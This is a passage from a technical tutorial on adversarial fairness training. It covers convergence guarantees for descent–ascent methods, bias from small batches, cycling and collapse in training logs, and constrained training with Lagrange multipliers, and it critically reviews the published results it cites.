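Gradient descent–ascent does not solve the inner problem at each step, so the adversary is always chasing a moving target. The analysis by Lin and colleagues bounds how far behind it falls. A rough version of the argument for the strongly concave case takes four steps:

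1. When the predictor moves, the best adversary $\phi^*(\theta)$ moves at most $\kappa$ times as far. One predictor step therefore shifts the target by about $\kappa\,\eta_\theta \|\nabla J\|$ at most.
2. With a learning rate of $1/\ell$, one ascent step closes about $1/\kappa$ of the adversary's distance to its target.
3. The two effects balance when the distance is about $\kappa^2 \eta_\theta \|\nabla J\|$. The resulting error in the predictor's gradient is at most $\ell$ times this distance.
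4. The predictor still moves downhill if that error is smaller than $\|\nabla J\|$, which requires $\eta_\theta$ to be below about $1/(\kappa^2 \ell)$.

The adversary's learning rate must therefore be about $\kappa^2$ times the predictor's. The convergence rate follows from the same calculation. While the gradient norm exceeds $\epsilon$, each step lowers $J$ by roughly $\eta_\theta \epsilon^2$. If $J$ starts $\Delta$ above its minimum, the norm can stay above $\epsilon$ for at most about $\kappa^2 \ell \Delta / \epsilon^2$ steps. The full proof allows the adversary to be far from its best response at some steps and bounds the sum of the errors instead. The final bound also includes a term for the adversary's initial distance from its best response. Fitting the adversary before min–max training makes this term small.

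If the objective is concave but not strongly concave, the best adversary can change abruptly. For example, when the selection-rate gap changes sign, the best absolute-error adversary reverses all its predictions, however small the change in the predictor. The objective's maximum value still changes slowly, so the proof tracks how far the current adversary's value falls below that maximum, instead of its distance from the best adversary. Because this control is weaker, the ratio of learning rates must grow as $1/\epsilon^4$ on full data, and the rates in the third row are much slower.

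Ratios this extreme aren't necessary in practice. In experiments on image classifiers trained to resist small perturbations, Lin and colleagues used a learning-rate ratio of 20, with one adversary step per predictor step. For the same training time, this gave better test accuracy than equal learning rates with 20 adversary steps per predictor step.

### The rates proved for fairness penalties

Baharlouei and colleagues proved two results for algorithms that compute the best adversary exactly from the whole training set. With a discrete attribute and the singular-vector adversary, training takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ iterations to reach a stationary point of the smoothed objective. This requires both the objective and its gradient to be Lipschitz, meaning that the rate at which each can change has a fixed upper limit. With a binary attribute and the closed-form table, on the order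 of $\epsilon^{-2}$ iterations are enough if the model gives every label at least a fixed minimum probability.

No method that uses only gradients can improve on the $\epsilon^{-2}$ rate for general nonconvex problems, even without a fairness penalty. Baharlouei and colleagues conclude that the extra computation for fairness is negligible, but the matching exponents do not show this because the rate hides a constant. By Lin and colleagues' analysis, $J$ can curve $1 + \kappa$ times as sharply as the shared objective, so the predictor may need correspondingly smaller steps. The measured 25% increase in training time on census data is better evidence of how much computation fairness adds. Baharlouei and colleagues also say that the learning task for discrete attributes "can be efficiently solved to optimality", but their theorems establish only stationarity.

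Lowy and colleagues extended the guarantees to small batches. Their algorithm takes one step for the predictor and one for the matrix $W$, and they applied Lin and colleagues' theorem to it:

| Setting | Order of computation |
|---|---|
| Any batch size, even one person | $\epsilon^{-5}$ stochastic gradients |
| Batches that grow as $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ stochastic gradients |
| Full training set at every step | $\epsilon^{-2}$ iterations |
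| No lower bound on label frequencies | $\epsilon^{-8}$ stochastic gradients |

The results in the first three rows require that the loss and the predicted probabilities be Lipschitz with Lipschitz gradients, that every group appear in the data, and that every label's average predicted probability stay above a fixed minimum throughout training. The theorem also requires the program to keep $W$ inside a large ball, though Lowy and colleagues got good results without this constraint.

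The third row counts iterations, each of which uses all $N$ people. Ignoring constants, full-data training requires $N\epsilon^{-2}$ gradients of individual cases, and single-case updates require $\epsilon^{-5}$. With 50,000 people, the two bounds are equal at $\epsilon \approx 0.027$. Single-case updates have the better bound only for solutions less accurate than this.

With stochastic gradients, the guarantee holds only on average, for a model drawn at random from all the training steps. If the average gradient norm is at most $\epsilon$, the chance of drawing a model whose gradient norm exceeds $10\epsilon$ is at most 10%. Developers usually keep the last model, which has no such guarantee.

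### Why small batches bias a squared penalty

Lowy and colleagues' result depends on gradients that are correct on average, and a penalty computed directly from batch frequencies does not provide them. Suppose a batch contains 16 people from each group, and the perfect classifier selects 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. Each group's selection rate in the batch has a variance of $0.6 \times 0.4/16 = 0.015$. The batch gap $\hat{g}$ is 0.2 on average, as it should be, but its square is too large:

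$$E[\hat{g}^2] = 0.2^2 + 0.015 + 0.015 = 0.07$$

The true squared gap is 0.04. The excess equals the variance of the scores within each group divided by the number of people from that group in the batch. It also distorts training, because the predictor can reduce it by giving everyone in a group a similar score, which lowers accuracy without narrowing the gap.

Dividing by a batch frequency creates a similar bias. If a label's frequency is 0.25 in half of the batches and 0.75 in the other half, the average frequency is 0.5, whose reciprocal is 2, but the average of the reciprocals is 2.67.

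Writing the square as a maximum solves the problem:

$$g^2 = \max_w \left( 2wg - w^2 \right)$$

For a fixed $w$, the expression in parentheses is linear in $g$, so replacing $g$ with $\hat{g}$ gives the right answer on average. At $w = 0.2$ the average is $0.08 - 0.04 = 0.04$. The matrix form of ERMI applies the same idea to every entry of $W$ and also removes the division by label frequencies. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) uses this form to train with added privacy noise, because there was no known unbiased gradient estimate for the direct formula.

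The adversary has to carry over from one batch to the next, because a program that refits $w$ to each batch sets it to $\hat{g}$, and the value is again $\hat{g}^2$, which averages 0.07. Fitting the adversary exactly therefore helps on the full data but hurts on small batches.

The difference shows up in experiments on census data. When Lowy and colleagues trained three competing methods on one person at a time, none did better than replacing random predictions with the majority label. Their own method, trained on batches of four, came close to its full-data results.

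Lowy and colleagues also list the log-loss method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell among the methods without unbiased gradients. This is true of its projected update, which divides one batch quantity by another. But the log loss of a fixed adversary is an average over people, so an ordinary log-loss penalty does have unbiased gradients. With a neural adversary, that penalty does not meet the concavity condition.

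### How demanding the assumptions are

The guarantee depends most on the average predicted probability of the rarest label. For ERMI, the curvature $\mu$ is $2\beta$ times this probability. If a classifier that accepted half of all applicants starts accepting only 1%, $\mu$ falls by a factor of 50. Even if $\ell$ stays the same, the factor $\kappa^3$ in the stochastic bound grows by a factor of 125,000. Training need not slow down that much, since the bound covers the worst case, but the theorem guarantees little for a model that rarely predicts one of the labels.

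Lowy and colleagues consider the assumption typically satisfied, because a softmax output is never exactly zero and the parameters stay in a bounded region. These conditions guarantee a positive minimum probability, but it may be tiny. If a yes/no classifier's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) can range from −10 to 10, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.000045. The penalty can also make the assumption fail. If a classifier rejects everyone, its predictions don't depend on the sensitive attribute, so a large $\beta$ can push the model towards a solution in which one label disappears. A developer can check for this by logging the smallest average label probability during training.

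Lowy and colleagues suggest adding a small quadratic penalty on $W$, which restores strong concavity but changes the measure. With a coefficient of 0.01, a label with a frequency of 0.01 contributes half as much to the ERMI sum as it should. With the same coefficient, a perfectly fair classifier scores about −0.02 instead of 0 when both labels are equally common.

The smoothness assumption excludes some common predictors, such as networks with rectified linear units. These units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so their gradient jumps at zero. Smooth activation functions avoid this, although the constants still depend on how large the weights become.

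Lowy and colleagues state that a larger penalty weight $\beta$ requires more iterations, and the constants in their appendix support this when $\beta$ is already large. The smoothness constant $\ell$ and the initial height $\Delta$ then grow in proportion to $\beta$, while $\kappa$ levels off, so doubling $\beta$ multiplies the iteration bound by about 4. With stochastic gradients, the noise variance also grows with $\beta^2$, so doubling $\beta$ multiplies the bound by about 16.

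The bound also gets worse at small $\beta$. Because the adversary's objective is multiplied by $\beta$, $\mu$ shrinks with $\beta$ and $\kappa$ grows without limit. Updating the adversary with the gradient of $D$ alone, as recommended earlier, largely avoids the problem.

### Sharper rates from 2026

Two papers from September 2026 give much better rates for methods that, like gradient descent–ascent, have no inner loop. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) covers exact gradients, and *Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang, Xu and Dai, 2026) covers stochastic gradients.

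| Adversary's objective | Gradients | Descent–ascent | New methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | Exact | $\kappa^2\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Strongly concave | Stochastic | $\kappa^3\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\kappa\epsilon^{-4}$, or $\kappa^{3/2}\epsilon^{-3}$ with variance reduction |
| Concave | Exact | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | $\epsilon^{-3}$ |
| Concave | Stochastic | $\epsilon^{-8}$ | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |

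Both methods use extragradient steps. In each one, the program takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step with those gradients. The adversary's updates also use momentum, and an extra term keeps the predictor near a slowly moving reference point. Variance reduction corrects the previous gradient estimate instead of computing a new one from scratch. It requires each case's gradient to change smoothly on average.

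Zhang, Xu and So also proved matching lower bounds for a broad class of gradient methods with exact gradients, so methods in that class can improve only the constants and lower-order terms. At $\kappa = 100$, the factor that depends on $\kappa$ drops from 10,000 to 10.

These results should apply to the table and matrix adversaries, whose objectives have the required concavity, but neither paper is about fairness. The stochastic method also needs large batches. In the strongly concave case, it spreads $\kappa\epsilon^{-4}$ gradient evaluations over about $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\epsilon^{-2}$ iterations, so the batch size must grow as $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\epsilon^{-2}$. It therefore cannot replace Lowy and colleagues' guarantee, which holds at any batch size. The results do not cover neural adversaries, because both papers assume concavity.

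The two papers distinguish stationarity of $J$ from game stationarity, in which each player's own gradient is small. The developer needs $J$ to be stationary, but a training log shows game stationarity. According to Lin and colleagues, when the objective is strongly concave in $\phi$, gradients of size $\epsilon/\kappa$ for both players ensure that $J$ is stationary to within order $\epsilon$. When the objective is only concave, the gradients must be as small as $\epsilon^2$ for the same guarantee.

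### What is proved about log-loss adversaries

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* gives a different kind of guarantee, without a convergence rate. Its first proposition states that, if both players converge, the adversary gains nothing from seeing the prediction. This assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, and that some setting of the predictor's weights gives everyone the same output. The other two propositions, given earlier, state that if an optimal adversary has a loss equal to $H(A)$, independence holds, and if its loss equals $H(A \mid Y)$, separation holds.

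Most neural networks violate the convexity and concavity assumptions, as noted in a footnote. The propositions therefore describe what a successful run would achieve but do not show that a run will succeed. They also depend on the adversary's function class. A linear adversary trained with squared error can rule out only linear relationships.

With a fixed penalty weight, convergence with an optimal adversary does not guarantee independence. In the running example, a log-loss penalty with a weight of about 5 leaves a gap of 0.1 when both players have converged. The optimal adversary's loss is then 0.688, below the 0.693 that independence requires.

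The first proposition uses the projected update to rule this out, which makes its convergence assumption hard to meet. After the projection, the remaining task gradient is perpendicular to the adversary's gradient $\mathbf{a}$, so it cannot cancel the term $\alpha\mathbf{a}$. The update is zero only where the adversary's loss and the prediction loss both have zero gradient. A predictor that satisfies independence is rarely also a stationary point of the prediction loss, so the weights generally settle only if the learning rate shrinks towards zero.

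### What a stationary point leaves open

A small gradient does not imply a small gap. Suppose the four acceptance probabilities in the running example come from four adjustable logits, and the prediction loss is log loss. Ordinary training has made the classifier very confident, so it scores every truly positive person 0.999 and everyone else 0.001. The penalty's gradient with respect to a logit contains the factor $0.999 \times 0.001$, so it is close to zero, and so is the gradient of the log loss. With $\beta = 2.5$, the gradient of $J$ has a norm of about 0.001, so the model is stationary to accuracy 0.001 before fairness training begins, but its gap is still 0.2. Stopping pretraining before the scores become extreme reduces this risk.

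Stationarity also does not imply a low prediction loss. For example, a network with one hidden layer, no hidden biases and all weights at zero gives everyone a score of 0.5, so its dependence is zero. If its activation is smooth and zero at zero, like the hyperbolic tangent, the gradient of $J$ is also zero for any $\beta$. In the running example, this network is wrong half the time. Random starting weights make this outcome unlikely, but the theorems do not exclude it.

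Most of the theorems concern the training data, but Lowy and colleagues proved one about the population the data came from. If the training cases are independent draws from that population and there are enough of them, a version of the algorithm that uses each case only once reaches a stationary point of the population objective using on the order of $\epsilon^{-5}$ stochastic gradients. The proof compares the algorithm with a hypothetical one that knows the true group frequencies, and shows that the difference vanishes as the sample grows.

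The theorem gives no formula for how many cases are enough, but each case supplies one gradient, so the number must be at least of order $\epsilon^{-5}$, or 100,000 for $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants. The theorem does not cover multiple passes over the data, which most developers make. It bounds the gradient of the population objective but not the selection-rate gap on new cases, although Lowy and colleagues describe it as a guarantee on unseen test data.

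## How training goes wrong and how to recognise it

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the log-loss adversary in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, call the method "hard to get right and often touchy" in the paper's open problems and say that the wrong hyperparameters make it diverge quickly.

The predictor's and adversary's loss curves are rarely enough to diagnose a bad run. A useful log also includes the signed selection-rate gap, the share of positive predictions, the spread of the scores, the adversary's loss next to its baseline, and the norm of the penalty's gradient with respect to $\theta$.

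### Cycling

Training can cycle even on the objective $\theta\phi$, the earlier example with its solution at the origin. When the predictor is a yes/no classifier, an absolute-error adversary has a similar objective, which is the signed selection-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the adversary's outputs for accepted and rejected people.

With simultaneous steps of size $\eta$, one round of training is

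$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \phi\end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix}1 & -\eta\\ \eta & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \phi\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are $1 \pm i\eta$. The imaginary part rotates the point around the solution. The modulus $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ exceeds 1 at every step size, so each step also moves the point farther from the solution, and 100 steps of size 0.1 multiply the distance by 1.64.

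If the adversary moves first and the predictor responds to its new value, the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1-\eta^2 & -\eta\\ \eta & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is 1, so the eigenvalues multiply to 1. For $\eta$ below 2 they are a complex conjugate pair, so each has modulus 1 and the point travels around an ellipse. At $\eta = 0.1$ its distance from the solution varies by only about 5%. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the general limit on the step size for objectives of this kind, which is 2 divided by the largest singular value of the matrix that couples the two players' parameters. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, state that alternating steps stay bounded at any step size. This is wrong, because at $\eta = 2.1$ one eigenvalue is about $-1.9$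 and the distance from the solution can grow without limit.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, explain why training can cycle in generative adversarial networks (GANs), and the same explanation applies here. While the predictor favours group 0, the adversary becomes more confident that accepted people belong to group 0. Its confidence peaks just as the gap between the groups reaches zero, so it pushes the predictor past the solution. The gap then grows in the other direction while the adversary unlearns its rule.

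The signed gap and the adversary's output oscillate regularly in the training log, a quarter of a cycle apart. A plot of the absolute gap is misleading because it falls to zero twice per cycle, so a developer who saves the model at one of those points may think training has succeeded.

A cycle takes about $2\pi/\eta$ steps, or 63 at $\eta = 0.1$. With separate learning rates, $\eta$ becomes $\sqrt{\eta_\theta\eta_\phi}$, so cutting the predictor's rate a hundredfold only makes the cycle ten times longer. Extra adversary steps don't help either, because on this objective $K$ small steps with the predictor frozen equal one step $K$ times as long, which shortens the cycle.

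### Damping the adversary

Subtracting $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\phi^2$ from the objective gives it curvature $\mu$ in the adversary's parameter. The matrix for simultaneous steps is now

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\eta\\ \eta & 1-\eta\mu\end{pmatrix}$$

For $\mu$ below 2, its eigenvalues are $1 - \tfrac{\eta\mu}{2} \pm i\eta\sqrt{1-\tfrac{\mu^2}{4}}$, with squared modulus

$$1 - \eta\mu + \eta^2$$

This is below 1 exactly when $\eta < \mu$. With a step size of 0.1, a curvature of 0.05 is too weak to stop the distance growing. A curvature of 0.2 shrinks it to about 60% in 100 steps, and a curvature of 1 shrinks it to about 1%. When the curvature exceeds 2, the rotation disappears, but the largest permitted step size falls again, to 0.54 at $\mu = 4$.

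Alternating steps need less damping than simultaneous steps. The eigenvalues of the alternating update have squared modulus $1 - \eta\mu$ as long as $\mu + \eta$ is below 2, so any positive curvature within that limit makes the steps converge.

Mescheder and colleagues penalise the squared slope of a neural adversary's output with respect to its input. They prove that GAN training with this penalty converges if it starts close enough to the solution and the learning rates are small. Adding random noise to the adversary's input has a similar effect. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) extends the analysis of the toy problem to a newer GAN loss and again finds that training circles the solution without the penalty and converges locally with it.

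Damping, which penalises the adversary's slope, is more likely to change the solution in fairness training than in image generation. When a GAN reaches its solution, the best adversary is flat, so the penalty has no effect there. A fairness penalty with a fixed weight $\beta$ usually leaves some dependence, and the best adversary is then not flat. Suppose the absolute-error adversary's output difference is $w$, between −1 and 1, and the gap is $g$. The adversary's maximum is $|g|$ when it maximises $wg$, but damping changes the objective to $wg - \tfrac{\mu}{2}w^2$, whose maximum is $g^2/(2\mu)$ for gaps up to $\mu$. In the running example, $\beta = 1$ closes the gap completely without damping but leaves a gap of 0.05 when $\mu = 0.1$.

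ERMI and the closed-form table for a binary attribute already contain a squared term in the adversary's weights, so they are damped without further bias. This is a good reason to prefer them when they fit the problem.

### Changing the steps instead of the objective

Other remedies keep the objective but change the updates. The extragradient step described earlier uses gradients computed at a trial point. An optimistic step has a similar effect but avoids the second gradient evaluation by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Both methods adjust each player's update for the other player's expected move. The table shows both methods applied to $\theta\phi$ with a step size of 0.1.

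| Method | Distance after 100 steps, relative to the start | Extra cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | None |
| Alternating | About 1 | An extra pass through the data |
| Alternating, averaging all points | About 0.2 | A second copy of the parameters |
| Alternating, momentum of −0.5 for one player | About 0.9 | The previous update |
| Optimistic | About 0.6 | The previous gradient |
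| Extragradient | About 0.6 | A second gradient evaluation |

Momentum adds a multiple of the previous update to the current one. Ordinary training uses a positive multiple, often 0.9, but Gidel and colleagues found that on this problem alternating steps diverged with a momentum of just 0.1 and converged with −0.1. In image generation, negative momentum for the adversary generally produced better images. A developer whose run oscillates should try zero momentum for the adversary before more elaborate fixes, since it adds no computation.

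Averaging the parameters works for alternating steps because the ellipse they trace is centred on the solution. It doesn't work for simultaneous steps, which move away from the solution too fast. For neural networks, averaging is only safe late in training, when the saved parameters are close together, because the average of two very different networks can be worse than either. The average should also cover at least one full cycle.

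There is little evidence on optimistic steps in fairness training. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague compared the standard Adam optimiser with an optimistic version of it on two sets of college applications. On the larger set, the optimistic version raised the ratio between the selection rates of low-income and other applicants from 84% to 99%, while accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.7%. On the smaller set, the ratio rose from 86% to 90%, but the reported gap between the groups grew from 0.028 to 0.072. The ratios and gaps are also hard to reconcile, because a ratio of 99.25% allows a gap of at most 0.0075, but the reported gap for the same model is 0.026. The two measures may have been calculated from different outputs, such as decisions and scores.

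Lowering the learning rate before stopping removes the jitter that random batches cause, but it does not make a cycling model converge. Mescheder and colleagues proved that the undamped toy problem keeps circling even with infinitely small steps. A decaying rate therefore freezes the model wherever it is on the circle, and the flat curves look like convergence. A simple test is to restore the learning rate and see whether the gap starts moving again.

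### An adversary that misses the dependence

An adversary can be too simple to represent the dependence, or train too slowly to keep up with the predictor. In both cases, the measured dependence falls while the true dependence does not. The predictor may even learn a form of dependence that the adversary cannot detect. With a logistic-regression adversary, the penalty does not discourage the uncorrelated score described earlier, which determines the group but leaves the adversary's loss at 0.693.

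One can tell whether the adversary was lagging behind the predictor or was too weak by freezing the predictor and continuing to train the adversary. It was lagging if its result on held-out data improves, and too weak if only a larger adversary does better.

An adversary loss of 0.693 does not by itself show that a representation is independent of the sensitive attribute. Raj, Prateek and colleagues (2026), in *When Popularity Fails*, trained a recommender system with adversaries that try to detect sensitive attributes. The loss of the adversary for users settled near 0.693, and they took this to confirm that the system's representation of users no longer depended on the attribute. But 0.693 is the baseline only for two groups of equal size and, if the adversary also receives the outcome, only when the outcome does not help predict the group. If 75% of cases came from one group, an adversary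 that ignored its input could reach 0.56, so a loss of 0.693 would show that it had not learned even the group sizes. Even a loss at the right baseline could mean that the adversary had failed to detect information that was still there.

Zhang and colleagues guarded against one such failure in the design of their adversary. It first transforms the predictor's score $\hat{y}$ into

$$s = \sigma\big((1+|c|)\,\sigma^{-1}(\hat{y})\big)$$

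where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $c$ is learned. A large $c$ turns the score into something close to a yes/no decision. Without the added 1, the adversary could set $c$ to zero, which would make $s$ equal 0.5 for everyone and cut the adversary off from the prediction.

If the adversary lags behind the predictor, more adversary steps fix this but increase its computing time proportionally. A larger network fixes a lack of capacity but overfits more easily. Each adversary gives only a lower bound on the dependence in the training data, so a developer can also train several with different starting weights or designs and base the penalty on the strongest. This multiplies the adversary's computing time by the number of adversaries. Zhang and colleagues raised the use of several adversaries only as an open question, in connection with image recognition.

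A closed-form adversary does not lag behind the predictor, but it works only for a restricted class of predictions or transformations. Its penalty is also biased if the program refits the adversary to each small batch.

### An adversary that is too confident

The opposite problem arises when the adversary identifies the group almost perfectly. If the adversary gives probability $q$ to a person's true group, the log loss changes with its logit at a rate of $1-q$, and the predictor's gradient from the penalty contains this factor. The factor is 0.4 at $q = 0.6$ but only 0.001 at $q = 0.999$, so the penalty barely changes the predictor when its output reveals the most about the group. In the training log, the adversary's loss is close to zero, the penalty's gradient is tiny and the fairness gap does not change.

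This is unlikely when the adversary receives a single score, because the groups' scores usually overlap. In the running example, even the best adversary is only 60% confident. The risk is greater when the adversary receives an internal representation with dozens of numbers.

GAN developers usually avoid the problem by giving the generator a different loss. The equivalent for two groups is to train the predictor to lower the adversary's loss on swapped group labels, which changes the factor from $1-q$ to $q$. The two players no longer share one objective, so the convergence theorems for min–max problems don't apply, and the predictor may be rewarded for making the adversary confidently wrong. Applying weight decay to the adversary or training it for fewer steps is a gentler remedy, but either can make the adversary too weak again.

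### Collapse, and the one-network design

A constant prediction satisfies independence and separation perfectly but is useless, and accuracy alone may not reveal the problem. In the census data common in this field, 75.9% of people earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts that class for everyone is 75.9% accurate. The clearest signs that a model's predictions are becoming constant are a shrinking spread of scores and a share of positive predictions near 0 or 1.

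Another sign is a fall in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague's larger dataset, switching an ordinary network to optimistic Adam raised its accuracy from 74.9% to 78.6% but lowered its AUROC from 71.8% to 63.1%. Both changes would be explained if the network's predictions drifted towards the majority class, but the paper does not report the share of positive predictions needed to check this.

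*One-Network Adversarial Fairness* (Adel, Valera and colleagues, 2019) discusses the most extreme case, in which a hidden layer maps every input to zero. The paper's design adds one layer near the top of an existing classifier, with two outputs above it, one for the task and one for the sensitive attribute. A gradient reversal step between the new layer and the attribute output trains the layer to hide the attribute, while training on the task output keeps the layer informative about the task.

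Adel and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that this design avoids the well-known difficulties of training two networks against each other. It saves engineering work, but the attribute output is still an adversary, with its own parameters and the opposite goal. Gradient reversal also updates both sides simultaneously, which is the less stable scheme on $\theta\phi$. The printed objective has the adversary maximising its own loss, contrary to the accompanying text, so implementers should check the sign.

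The network can still suffer from mode collapse, in which the layer represents only a small part of the data well. One remedy is to make each batch as varied as possible, by starting with a few random cases and repeatedly adding the case from a pool that least resembles those already chosen. Over ten random splits, this raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.0% on the census data and from 88.4% to 88.7% on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset. The independence gap fell from 0.14 to 0.13 on the census data but rose from 0.08 to 0.11 on COMPAS, so the benefit for fairness is unclear. A batch chosen this way is also no longer a random sample, so its gradient is biased.

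### A penalty weight that is too large

Raising $\beta$ has diminishing returns even when training works. In the running example, raising it from 2.5 to 25 narrows the best gap from 0.1 to 0.01 and increases the error from 5% to 9.5%. Another tenfold increase narrows the gap to 0.001 and adds less than half a percentage point of error. Adel and colleagues similarly found that accuracy hardly changed for weights between 1 and 3.

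A large weight also lengthens the predictor's steps. If we repeat the earlier hand calculation with the same learning rate of 0.1 but $\beta = 25$, the gap after one round is 0.48 in the opposite direction instead of 0.01, and the error is 34%. After the second round, the predictor accepts 98% of group 0 and 2% of group 1. The adversary is exact throughout, so a better one would not help, but lowering the learning rate to 0.01 would make the gap settle at 0.01.

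Raj and colleagues report a sweep with some of the same features:

| Adversarial weight | Training, as they describe it | Test items in the top ten recommendations | Exposure fairness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Stable | 8.0% | 0.612 |
| 0.01 | Moderate | 7.6% | 0.573 |
| 0.1 | Unstable | 7.0% | 0.523 |

Increasing the adversarial weight a hundredfold made the recommendations less accurate and less fair. Instability explains this better than the trade-off between fairness and utility that Raj and colleagues describe, because in a trade-off one of the two should improve. The evidence for instability is limited, though, because the fairness score measures how evenly film genres appear in the recommendations, which is not what the adversaries penalise, and Raj and colleagues report no repeat runs. Repeating the training at the largest weight with a lower learning rate would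 have shown whether the weight itself was the problem.

A high weight also magnifies the small-batch bias described earlier. Accuracy then falls while the dependence on held-out data stays the same.

### Runs that disagree

Wang, Khalili and Zhang, in *Towards Fair Representation Learning in Knowledge Graph with Stable Adversarial Debiasing*, trained models to predict film ratings, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They ran each method ten times with the same data split, starting weights and settings. The results still differed:

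| Method | Separation gap, mean ± standard deviation | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 10.3 ± 1.8 points | 2,000 |
| Adversary | 8.4 ± 1.3 points | 2,000 |
| Adversary, spectral normalisation | 7.9 ± 0.7 points | 4,000 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the variation to adversarial training, but their results are mixed. The gap varied more without an adversary than with the plain one, but it varied most, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, when they combined the adversary with a different kind of weight normalisation. Whatever the cause, a single run of each method is weak evidence. If the results are roughly normally distributed, one run with the adversary would look less fair than one run without it about 20% of the time. They also trained the adversary for 20 epochs for every epoch of the predictor, so giving the adversary many steps does not make runs agree.

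Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that no layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Wang and colleagues applied it to the part of the network that builds the representation. This nearly halved the spread of the gap, but training took twice as many epochs. With ten runs per method, the reduction in spread is at the edge of what chance could produce, and chance could easily explain the half-point improvement in the mean. Performance got worse when they tried spectral normalisation on the adversary and the final prediction layers.

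They also picked the fairest model with more than 40% accuracy from each run, which lowered the adversarial method's average gap from 8.4 to 6.1 points. But they had split the data only into training and test sets, so some of that improvement is probably luck on the test data. Choosing among saved models is a sensible response to an unstable run if a separate validation set is used to choose.

### From symptom to test

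| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The signed gap swings regularly through zero | Cycling | Damp the adversary or use optimistic steps; the swings should shrink |
| The curves go flat only when the learning rate decays | A frozen cycle | Restore the rate and see whether the gap moves |
| The measured dependence falls but the gap in decisions does not | Weak or slow adversary, or a penalty that equalises only average scores | Freeze the predictor; train the same adversary further, then a larger one on the scores |
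| The adversary's loss stays above its baseline | Untrained adversary | Compare it with an adversary that sees only the group sizes, or only the outcome for separation |
| The adversary's loss and the penalty's gradient are both near zero | Saturated adversary | Add weight decay to the adversary and see whether the gradient recovers |
| The gap is near zero and accuracy equals the majority share | Collapse | Plot the scores and check AUROC |
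| Accuracy and fairness both worsen as $\beta$ rises | Predictor steps too long | Cut the predictor's learning rate in proportion |
| Accuracy falls as $\beta$ rises but held-out dependence does not | Penalty fitted to noise in the batches | Repeat with much larger batches |
| Identical settings give different gaps | Run-to-run variation | Run at least ten seeds and compare the difference between methods with their spread |

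## Stating fairness as a constraint and updating Lagrange multipliers

With a fixed penalty weight, a developer who needs a gap of at most 0.1 has to train, measure the gap, change the weight and train again. The alternative is to write the limit into the problem:

$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\theta) \le \tau$$

Here $D(\theta)$ is a group gap or a dependence measure, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. The Lagrangian adds the violation to the loss, multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

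$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \left[ L(\theta) + \lambda\,(D(\theta) - \tau) \right]$$

If $D$ exceeds $\tau$, the maximum over $\lambda$ is infinite, and otherwise it is just $L(\theta)$. The best predictor is therefore the most accurate one that meets the limit. Training replaces the maximum with one small step per round, known as dual ascent:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda (D(\theta) - \tau)\big)$$

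The derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $\lambda$ is the constraint violation, so this update is gradient ascent on $\lambda$. The outer maximum, called a projection, keeps $\lambda$ from turning negative, because a negative $\lambda$ would reward dependence. The predictor's step is the same as in penalised training, with $\lambda$ in place of the penalty weight $\beta$.

In the running example, each unit of gap removed costs half a unit of error. Suppose the developer limits the squared gap to 0.01, sets $\eta_\lambda$ to 100, and retrains the predictor fully after each multiplier step:

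| Round | Multiplier | Best gap for that multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 2.69 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 2.51 | 0.0995 |

The multiplier settles at 2.5, the weight that an earlier section found by solving for it.

### What the two numbers mean

The penalty weight sets the trade-off between error and dependence, and the resulting gap depends on the data. A weight of 2.5 on the squared gap leaves a gap of 0.1 when the groups are equal in size. If group 1 is a tenth of the population, errors on that group add less to the overall error, and the same weight leaves a gap of 0.02. A constraint with a tolerance of 0.1 limits the gap to at most 0.1 in both cases.

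Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, note that when there are several requirements, penalty weights can interact in unexpected ways, whereas a constraint such as 80% recall in India means the same thing however many other constraints the model has. Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, list direct control of the largest disparity as an advantage of their method over an earlier private training method that penalises ERMI.

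This clarity depends on the units of $D$. In the running example, limiting ERMI to 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1. But if one group is 1% of the population, the perfect classifier meets the same limit with a gap of 0.2, because its ERMI is only 0.0016. A tolerance on a dependence measure can be nearly as hard to interpret as a penalty weight, so it is better to constrain the gap itself where possible.

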